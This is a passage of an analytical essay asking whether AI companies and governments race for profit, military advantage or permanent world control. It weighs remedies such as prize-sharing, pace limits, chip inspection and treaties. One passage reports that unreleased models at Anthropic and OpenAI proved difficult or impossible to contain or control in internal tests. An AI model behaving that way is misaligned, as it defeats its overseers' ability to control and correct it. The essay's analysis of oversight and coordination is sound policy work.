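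One part of Anthropic's business plan would suit a bid for control just as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Closing the loop is a way for a company that wants customers to make better products sooner, but it would also be the main route to an unbeatable lead for a company that wanted a singleton.

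Anthropic stated in its November amendment that it does not plan to let its model Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). This limit concerns who supervises the work, not how large a lead Anthropic may build.

A securities filing is good evidence about a company's finances, because misstating them risks lawsuits and prosecution, but poor evidence about a wish for power, because no company's lawyers would put that in writing. Anthropic warned investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "destabilize the geopolitical order" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning shows that the company takes the danger seriously, but not that it hopes to hold that power itself.

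Near-term sales can't be the motive of every developer. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. According to the table, this would be expected of a company bidding for control, but the company gave safety as its reason, and its investors presumably hoped for a very large profit later.

### Military spending and the Pentagon dispute

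Much of the American military's known AI work is narrow. Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video. The Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than Anthropic alone took in during the third quarter of 2026.

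The Pentagon also buys general models. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum equalled about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the time, and about one day's a year later. Defence contracts therefore fund little of the race. Military rivalry may still speed up the race indirectly, if it leads governments to regulate less or approve power plants sooner.

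In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, whose urgency and ambition he compared to the Manhattan Project's. Its main task was to use federal data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research. This could help with weapons, but stopping other countries from building AI was not among the order's stated aims.

In February 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. It objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing "We don’t need it, we don’t want it", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and Nolan reports that a district court largely sided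 with it in August but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

A government that expected superintelligence to decide who ruled the world would probably not cut itself off from one of the few companies close to building it. It would have more reason to take the company over, which Nolan's account of the filing includes among the political risks. The quarrel was about surveillance and weapons, which are ordinary military concerns. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its limits, so neither military sales nor profit alone explains what it did.

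This is better evidence of what the government believed in February than of what it would do later. Officials who thought a rival was months from superintelligence might quickly change their minds about what they needed.

### From holding China back to selling it chips

Chip controls have looked more like an attempt at a permanent lead than any other American policy. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced chips. Unlike a country that wants only to defend itself, one that wants the largest possible lead can't decide that its lead is big enough.

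When the US Commerce Department announced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, its official reasons were that China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own people. The United States would have the same worries about an ordinary military rival. But fears about AGI also played a part, so the policy probably had more than one motive from the start.

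Under Trump, the government partly reversed course. In April 2025, it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August, it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent. He excluded Nvidia's newest chips.

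One would expect a government that wants both export earnings and a military edge to sell good chips and keep back the best. A government seeking permanent control would be unlikely to let its main rival buy useful training chips in return for a quarter of the sale price. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that China should buy enough American technology to get its developers "addicted" to it, but such dependence gives limited power over a country already working hard to make its own chips.

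The change also provides a rough test. If the attempt to hold China back for good had been the main thing driving American developers, they should have slowed down once the government relaxed it. They didn't, and METR found that Anthropic, at least, had sped up by October 2026. The test is rough because AI was improving rapidly at the same time, and because looser controls might have made some companies hurry for fear that China would catch up.

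Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic turned away firms controlled by China, and that Amodei listed this among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially. Profit doesn't explain the refusal, but ordinary military rivalry does, and so does the hope of keeping democracies permanently ahead, which Amodei had expressed in 2024.

### Models that stay inside the company

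A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, so internal models may be the best place to look for evidence of an attempt to gain control. In 2026, Anthropic kept several models wholly or partly to itself.

Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February, but made them generally available only in June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, the only outside users were a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Treating the delay as a sacrifice makes sense if the aim is to sell models. A company that wanted control would lose much less by waiting, because it could keep using the models in its own research.

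Withholding a model can also be good publicity. In April, Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic's decision could benefit the company in the long run, as it was reportedly preparing to sell shares. OpenAI similarly withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear that people would use it to generate convincing fake text, then released it nine months later.

In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its best released model. The company had no plans to release Model 2 but used it "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a stronger model in-house and using it to speed up the company's own work is close to the table's prediction for a bid for control.

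Anthropic offered a simpler explanation when it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's risk report also described a Model 1, broadly similar to the Mythos models, that it did not expect to use widely even internally. Model 2 was a much smaller advance than the first Mythos model, so it may not have been worth the cost of more safety tests and of running it for customers. Anthropic also continued to sell very strong models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

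By late November, the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown much larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about discussions among staff. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

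According to Mills, the models were held back for safety, and employees feared that executives would put profits first. If the employees are right, the pressure inside these companies is to release models too early, which suggests a commercial motive. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn’t make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

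How a company uses the models it withholds can help show whether it is motivated by safety or a desire for control. If it can't control a model and is worried about safety, it should limit what its own staff do with it, let outsiders examine it, and slow the training of the next one. A company seeking control would use the model to develop its successor as fast as possible. But the two motives can lead to much the same result. If a company honestly judges a model too dangerous to sell but safe enough for its own researchers, its research speeds up while its customers and competitors can't use the model.

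If a company withheld its models for safety but kept developing them internally, rivals would see its lead grow and have to guess why. One commentator told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it kept going internally while others slowed down. Withholding models for safety could therefore start the kind of race that people fear from a bid for control, even if no company intends to make such a bid.

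### When talk of control is a sales pitch

People's stated motives may not be their real ones. American companies have warned about China when they wanted government money or lighter rules, and they can use talk of superintelligence for the same purposes. It can help them persuade investors that a small stake now could be worth a great deal later, and officials that any delay might be fatal. Anthropic has claimed that it may soon be close to self-improving AI. 凤凰网 reports the sceptical view that this claim may be part of a sales pitch, since a share prospectus is partly an advertisement.

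Mowshowitz reads the October filing the other way. He thinks Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. In both readings the company chooses its words to suit investors, so its public statements are weak evidence of its aims, whether they sound grand or modest.

Talk of building a singleton can speed up the race even if nobody means it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and had $131 billion of it on hand. If even a small part of that came from investors who hoped for a share in world dominance, their hope helped pay for chips, whether or not the founders shared it. A rival government may also believe the talk. But a company that claims to be building something able to rule the world also gives people a reason to regulate it. Amodei has asked for a law that would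 slow down his own company along with its competitors, which suggests that he doesn't talk about the danger only to avoid rules.

### Three views of what the aim adds

One view is that the aim of a singleton adds very little, because commercial motives are enough to cause a race. Anthropic's growth gives any company a reason to hurry, and commercial rivalry can make products less safe even when the prize is far smaller than control of the world. Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that pressure to keep up with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its schedule at the expense of safety.

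This view explains the present pace well, but not why some of the contenders exist. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic entered the race partly because they did not want to leave powerful AI to others. If an extra lab does as much harm as in Gan's model, the prospect of lasting control may have worsened the race mainly by bringing in new companies, even if they now behave much like ordinary businesses.

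People who think the aim of a singleton adds a great deal to other motives can cite the danger the contenders accept. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Few people would risk their own lives at those odds for an ordinary profit, so the contenders seem to want something larger. Gan's result also supports this view, since labs facing so much danger would go far more slowly if they had no prize to compete for.

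However, Gan's labs compete only for a market, so his result shows that a contest can make a dangerous race fast, not that the contest has to be for control. The argument from danger also weighs the prize against the total risk, rather than the risk one company could remove by leaving. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company stays in the race and 18 per cent if it leaves, because its rivals will carry on. Leaving would lower the risk by only 2 percentage points, so a fortune, or the hope of being a good influence, might be enough to make the executive stay. The total risk shows how much everyone would gain by stopping together, but it is a poor guide to how large a prize it takes to keep one company in.

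A third view is that the aim of building a singleton mainly makes the race harder to end, and might not make it faster. Companies that compete for customers can share technology under a contract that a court will enforce. They can also accept a common limit on the pace of development, because each keeps its customers while the limit lasts. Armies can settle for parity. But nobody could enforce a contract against a singleton, and during a pause each contender would wonder what the others were doing in secret.

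So far, the leading American companies mostly behave as if they expect to keep coexisting. They sell through one another's marketplaces, and six AI and chip companies have agreed to let outsiders audit their safety controls. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. A company could set that condition because it feared losing customers or because it feared losing everything to a rival's singleton.

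Commercial motives explain most of what the leading companies have visibly done up to 2026, and the American government has acted more like an exporter and a military rival than a country seeking permanent control. The hope of control may make them go much faster, but this is unproven. The third view seems the most likely to matter later. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use and those models do most of the research, the companies will have less to sell relative to what they hold back, and their rivals will find it harder to believe that they only want customers.

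### Events that could separate the motives

A sharp fall in investment or sales would be the clearest test of whether a company is racing for profit or for control. A company that wanted profits would protect its products and cut unprofitable research, while one that wanted control would cut its products first. Anthropic would be an especially informative case because its investors will have limited power over it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through a share that carries no right to profits, and a trust with no financial interest will generally choose a majority of the board. If Anthropic kept racing at a loss, pressure from impatient investors would therefore be a poor explanation. Fear of a worse rival could still explain it, so to rule that out, the founders would also have to say what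 they would do if that rival stopped.

A law imposing the waiting period that Amodei proposes would be another test. A commercial company would probably accept the law fairly readily if it also bound competitors, because the company would keep its customers in the meantime. A company that hoped to win control, or feared that someone else would, would probably worry much more about cheating and ask for much stricter inspections. The responses of companies that are behind would be the most informative, since a leader may support such a law to protect its position.

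Beliefs about the technology could also change. Suppose researchers found good evidence that automated AI research would run into diminishing returns, so that no developer could get more than a few months ahead. Companies that cared about sales would carry on, because better models would still sell. Anyone racing for control, or to stop somebody else from getting it, would have much less reason to hurry.

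Outsiders can already begin collecting some of the evidence. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish quarterly accounts. If it and its competitors also reported how much computing they used for customers and for research, and how long they used each new model internally before selling it, investors and governments could see whether the gap between internal use and release was growing. If the gap closed whenever better safeguards were ready, that would suggest safety had been the reason for the wait. If it kept growing after the safeguards were ready, while customers were offering to pay for the withheld models, neither safety nor profit would explain it well.

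## Whether a singleton could be reached without a race

People want a singleton because it could enforce agreements that nobody can enforce now, but they race to build it because the winner would take so much. To reach one without a race, they would have to reduce what the winner takes and still give the singleton the power to enforce agreements.

### Sharing the prize

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that projects commit early to a common good principle, under which superintelligence would serve all of humanity. A company could keep its ordinary profits but promise to distribute anything above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, to everyone in the world. Few companies expect to earn that much, so they would give up little expected profit by making the promise. The promise is easiest to make while nobody knows who will win, because a general agreement to share then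 looks like a good deal to everyone.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, develops this idea into a detailed proposal in which the share a company owes rises with its profits as a fraction of world output. Under one possible schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. Anthropic would owe nothing at present, since even its revenue, running at $68 billion a year, is below 0.1 per cent of world output, which is more than $100 billion. A company whose profits reached a tenth of world output would owe 18 per cent of them, and one whose profits reached half of world output would owe 44 per cent.

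In Tan's model of two states racing to deploy AGI, 44 per cent is also about what the loser must receive before the states stop deploying at an expected loss. His formula for the necessary share is

$$S^*=\frac{(1-\pi)D}{I+2(1-\pi)D},$$

which comes to 0.44 in the earlier example, where deployment costs 1, a disaster costs each state 10 and the AI has a 60 per cent chance of working. Tan derives it by asking when states would wait as long as a planner who counted both states' losses. Asking only that no state deploy at an expected loss gives exactly the same formula.

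| Share promised to the loser | Prize at which a state would rather lead than follow | Prize at which leading is worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 11.1 |
| 40% | 8.33 | 13.9 |
| 44% | 15 | 15 |

Promising a quarter of the prize makes states wait for a prize twice as large, but it also slightly widens the range in which they deploy at a loss. Most of the improvement comes from raising the share from 25 to 44 per cent, so a token share would achieve little.

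The necessary share rises with the harm a disaster would do but never passes one half. It is 49 per cent if the harm is 100, and a third if the harm is 10 and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of working. Nobody knows these values, so Tan recommends promising more than the formula requires, because too much delay would lose only finite benefits. At an even split, however, the loser gets as much as the winner without paying to deploy, so each state would rather wait for the other.

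In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller share for the loser is enough. Two teams that know nothing about their own strength take full precautions if the loser gets a third of the prize, half as much as the winner.

Both calculations assume that all the money goes to the loser, whereas a windfall clause spreads it over the whole world. If the winner paid everyone equally, a rival such as China, with a sixth of the world's people, would get a sixth of the payment, and the winner would have to give away at least 76 per cent of the prize to meet Tan's condition. The winner could reassure China for less by making a deal with it alone, but that would leave out most of humanity.

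Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a more general case for sharing in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that if AI makes the world many times richer, everyone can have far more than they have today, and the extra gain from taking everything is small compared with the risk of trying.

Suppose that two equal powers each have wealth of 1, and that AI raises the total from 2 to 2,000. An even split multiplies each power's wealth by 1,000, and taking everything multiplies it by 2,000. If each power values every tenfold increase at 1, the even split is worth 3 and taking everything is worth 3.3. If a failed grab for everything would leave a power with its original wealth, it should accept the split whenever the grab has more than a 9 per cent chance of failing.

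The argument works for wealth, because people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. It works less well for security, since a rich country can still be at a stronger one's mercy. It does not apply to someone who wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible and can create twice as many with twice the resources.

Prize-sharing also works only if the winner pays. A windfall clause is a contract, and a court can enforce it as long as the court is stronger than the company. Nobody could enforce it against a singleton, so the loser would face the commitment problem Fearon described. The promise is most reliable in a race for profits, where the loser has least to fear.

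Tan suggests that developers deposit some money with an independent custodian before deploying. A developer that deployed without a safety certificate would lose the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong. His formula, however, assumes that the developer loses it only if the AI fails, which gives a deposit of 20 in the example. If the developer lost it for any uncertified deployment, as his description implies, 8 would be enough. Tan admits, though, that a state might consider total dominance worth losing the deposit.

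### Joining the leader

OpenAI offered a different remedy in its 2018 Charter. It pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The companies would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Fewer contenders make the race safer in Gan's model, but a leader that also received its former rival's chips could go faster than the model allows.

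The clause has had no visible effect so far. In November 2026, Anthropic briefly took the lead and expected its future models to speed up AI research dramatically. OpenAI responded by releasing a competing model about a week later. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it may have thought that AGI was more than two years away or that Anthropic was not careful enough. But OpenAI judges both conditions itself, and a company that entered the race because it distrusted its rivals will seldom trust one of them with AGI.

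Britain did something similar with its atomic bomb project, which began before the United States had a serious one. In 1943, it agreed to merge its work into the Manhattan Project. The two governments promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. But in 1946, Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

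Joining the leader removed a contender for a few years, during a war against a common enemy. But the leader broke its side of the bargain, even though it was a close ally and far from a singleton. A company thinking of helping a rival reach AGI would want more than a promise, such as shares, board seats or its own staff running the safety tests.

### One project for several countries

Governments could avoid a race by building superintelligence together. The project would have to include China and every other serious contender, because merging only the American labs would leave a foreign rival to race against.

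Governments that built a singleton AI jointly would find it hard to decide who should control it. If a majority could direct the AI, the minority would be at the majority's mercy, much as if they had lost a race. If every government had a veto, each would be safe from the others, but any one of them could block a decision, and the frustrated governments might then start their own project.

Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, offers a partial precedent. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. Other countries joined anyway, because a small share of a working system was better than none, and later negotiations reduced the American share. However, a country that disliked Intelsat's decisions risked losing only some telephone revenue. Few governments would accept a minority of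 the votes in a body that could overpower them.

Technical safeguards might help with control. The members could encrypt the AI and divide the keys among themselves, so that it would run only if enough of them agreed. But the country hosting the data centre could try to seize the AI while it was unlocked. Scientists from every member country would also learn how to build another one. To keep its members in, the project would need some way to detect and stop a breakaway project, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

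### A common limit on pace

A shared limit on pace avoids the question of who should own the result, because labs that slow down equally keep their relative positions. In Gan's model, the best common rule removes most of the danger.

Each lab would still want to cheat. At the pace set by that rule, a lab that secretly saved a month would raise its expected value by about 2.75 per cent, while the extra danger from its own research would lower it by only about 0.08 per cent. Labs would therefore not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly. To deter cheating, an authority with an even chance of catching a lab would have to fine it more than about 5 per cent of its expected value for each month saved.

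A government could impose such a fine on a company competing for customers, but it couldn't collect from one that had used the extra month to become a singleton. Inspectors would have to catch the cheating before the race ended.

Competing companies may also break the law if they agree on a limit among themselves, because competition authorities distrust agreements to hold back output. Gan notes that American guidance is more lenient toward joint safety standards, whose benefits are weighed against their harms. He thinks his model supports distinguishing limits on research from agreements on prices, but not a blanket exemption. A limit set by Congress, like the waiting period Amodei proposes, would avoid most of this problem.

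### What the White House Accord leaves out

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 brought the main American companies together but did not limit their pace. Its title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

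1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outsider check them too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. None of the four steps addresses how fast a company trains its next model.

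*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start.

Gan therefore expects labs to have as much reason to hurry as before, and to give up part of any safety gain to go faster. Suppose the audits made safety research a quarter more productive. If the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they would raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

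Requiring the four steps by law would not change this incentive. The auditors could be more useful if Congress also limited the pace of capability research, since they would already have access to a company's systems and could check how much computing power it was using for that research.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan's other way of slowing the labs is to have every discovery about capabilities published immediately, and this needs no limit. A lab that worked harder would move all the labs forward together, so it would gain no head start and would bear the full effect of its own haste.

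Publication would slow the labs even more than awarding the prize by lottery. A lottery would also remove the contest, but each lab would still ignore the danger it creates for the others.

Delays in sharing discoveries would bring back some of the contest. If a lab could keep a discovery to itself for three months and use it to arrive three months before two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would rise by about 5 percentage points. Labs could also keep their best work secret while publishing the rest. Rules that make a lab disclose how much it spends on safety wouldn't prevent this, because they wouldn't reveal the lab's discoveries.

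Publication also undermines one of the main reasons for wanting a singleton, keeping devastating technologies from spreading too widely. If every lab in the world can read how to build the most capable AI, so can states and groups that nobody wants to have it. Gan's model leaves out both this danger and foreign rivals. The labs could instead share discoveries only with one another, under inspection, but they would then need an authority to prevent leaks and exclude outsiders.

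### What inspectors could check

All of these arrangements work better if each party can see whether the others are keeping their word. AI has become easier to inspect than Shulman and Armstrong expected in 2011, because the most advanced systems now depend on enormous data centres and on chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors can find the data centres by their heat and power use, and they could keep a register of chips from the factory onwards.

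Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check what they are being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that accounted for them. The inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the history was genuine.

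Random checks can be effective even when they cover few chips. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a forbidden project, checking 300 chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. But this holds only if the chips are on the register and nobody has tampered with the records, so the checks would miss smuggled chips.

Ideas are much harder to inspect. A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train AI can keep it secret, and the method may let a small hidden data centre do what once needed a large one. A treaty that limited only chips would have to tighten the limit as methods improved. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a company's AIs were answering customers or designing their own successors, since the same chips can do both.

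Tan wants monitoring built into chips, compulsory outside audits, and requirements that developers be able to interpret what their AI is doing. He would combine these measures with prize-sharing to discourage a losing state from deploying in desperation.

His payoffs show how much sharing could help. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the leader's AI has a 60 per cent chance of working, and the laggard's has a 30 per cent chance. With the same costs as before, and nothing for the loser, the laggard expects −2 if it deploys first and −4 if it waits, so it deploys. If each side has promised the other a quarter of the prize, the laggard expects −3.5 from deploying and −1 from waiting, so it waits. Even a 12 per cent share would be enough, as long as the laggard believes that the leader will share the prize as promised. The laggard needs a smaller share here than in Tan's general formula because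 its AI is only half as likely to work as the leader's.

### Whether an enforced treaty would be a singleton

A treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence without permission would meet part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but probably not all of it. A singleton would also control taxes and territory, which an inspectorate enforcing the treaty would leave to governments.

An AI treaty's supremacy would depend on whether members could leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The nuclear treaty had inspectors, but nobody was both able and willing to stop a determined state. An AI treaty with the same weakness would not be a singleton, and fear of a sudden withdrawal could restart the race. If the members could reliably stop anyone who left, including a nuclear power, they would together act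 as a singleton on this one subject.

In 1946 the United States proposed something close to a singleton by agreement for nuclear energy. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. A leader in AI would face the same timing problem. It would have to either give up its advantage before it could be sure of the inspections or ask its rivals to accept inspections while it kept that advantage.

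A limited treaty might be enough to end the race. It would not solve the other problems Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve, such as the exploitation of digital workers, but governments could deal with those through later agreements.

Governments have not yet come close to forming a singleton by agreement. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, they agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. The declaration also calls for the widespread adoption of AI. It is evidence that governments want to cooperate, but agreeing that a danger is shared is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors. There is some public pressure for a stronger agreement, including from a campaign called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

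### A race for better terms

Negotiating over a future singleton could itself start a race. A country with more chips and capable models when it signs can demand better terms, so each country has a reason to build more before the talks end.

Something like this happened at the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, where the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in proportions close to those of their existing fleets. The American plan would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that the Americans counted as unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it, and the other two countries got extra new ships in return. The treaty still stopped a much larger building programme, so it was worth making despite the bargaining over its terms.

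A permanent agreement would be harder to negotiate. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it but also more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 a year, and one side can get 55 a year instead of 50 by delaying its signature for a year. It loses 50 once and gains 5 in every later year, so holding out is worthwhile only if the agreement lasts more than eleven years. A singleton might last forever, so both sides would have more reason to hold out, and they would go on racing while they did.

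Negotiators could reduce this incentive by basing each country's limit on the chips it had before the talks began. They could also first agree on a temporary limit, which would slow development while they argued about permanent institutions. Each renewal would give countries another reason to prepare, but less would depend on any one set of terms.

Even a hard-fought negotiation should be less dangerous than a race to win everything. If one side gets 55 and the other 45, and a disaster would leave both with nothing, enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model is 0.18, compared with 1 when the loser gets nothing. This advantage depends on the sides being able to divide what they are bargaining over, as they can with money, chips and votes. But if they planned to hand final authority to a single AI, they would also have to agree on whose instructions or values it would follow, and a side that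 lost that argument might have no chance to reopen it.
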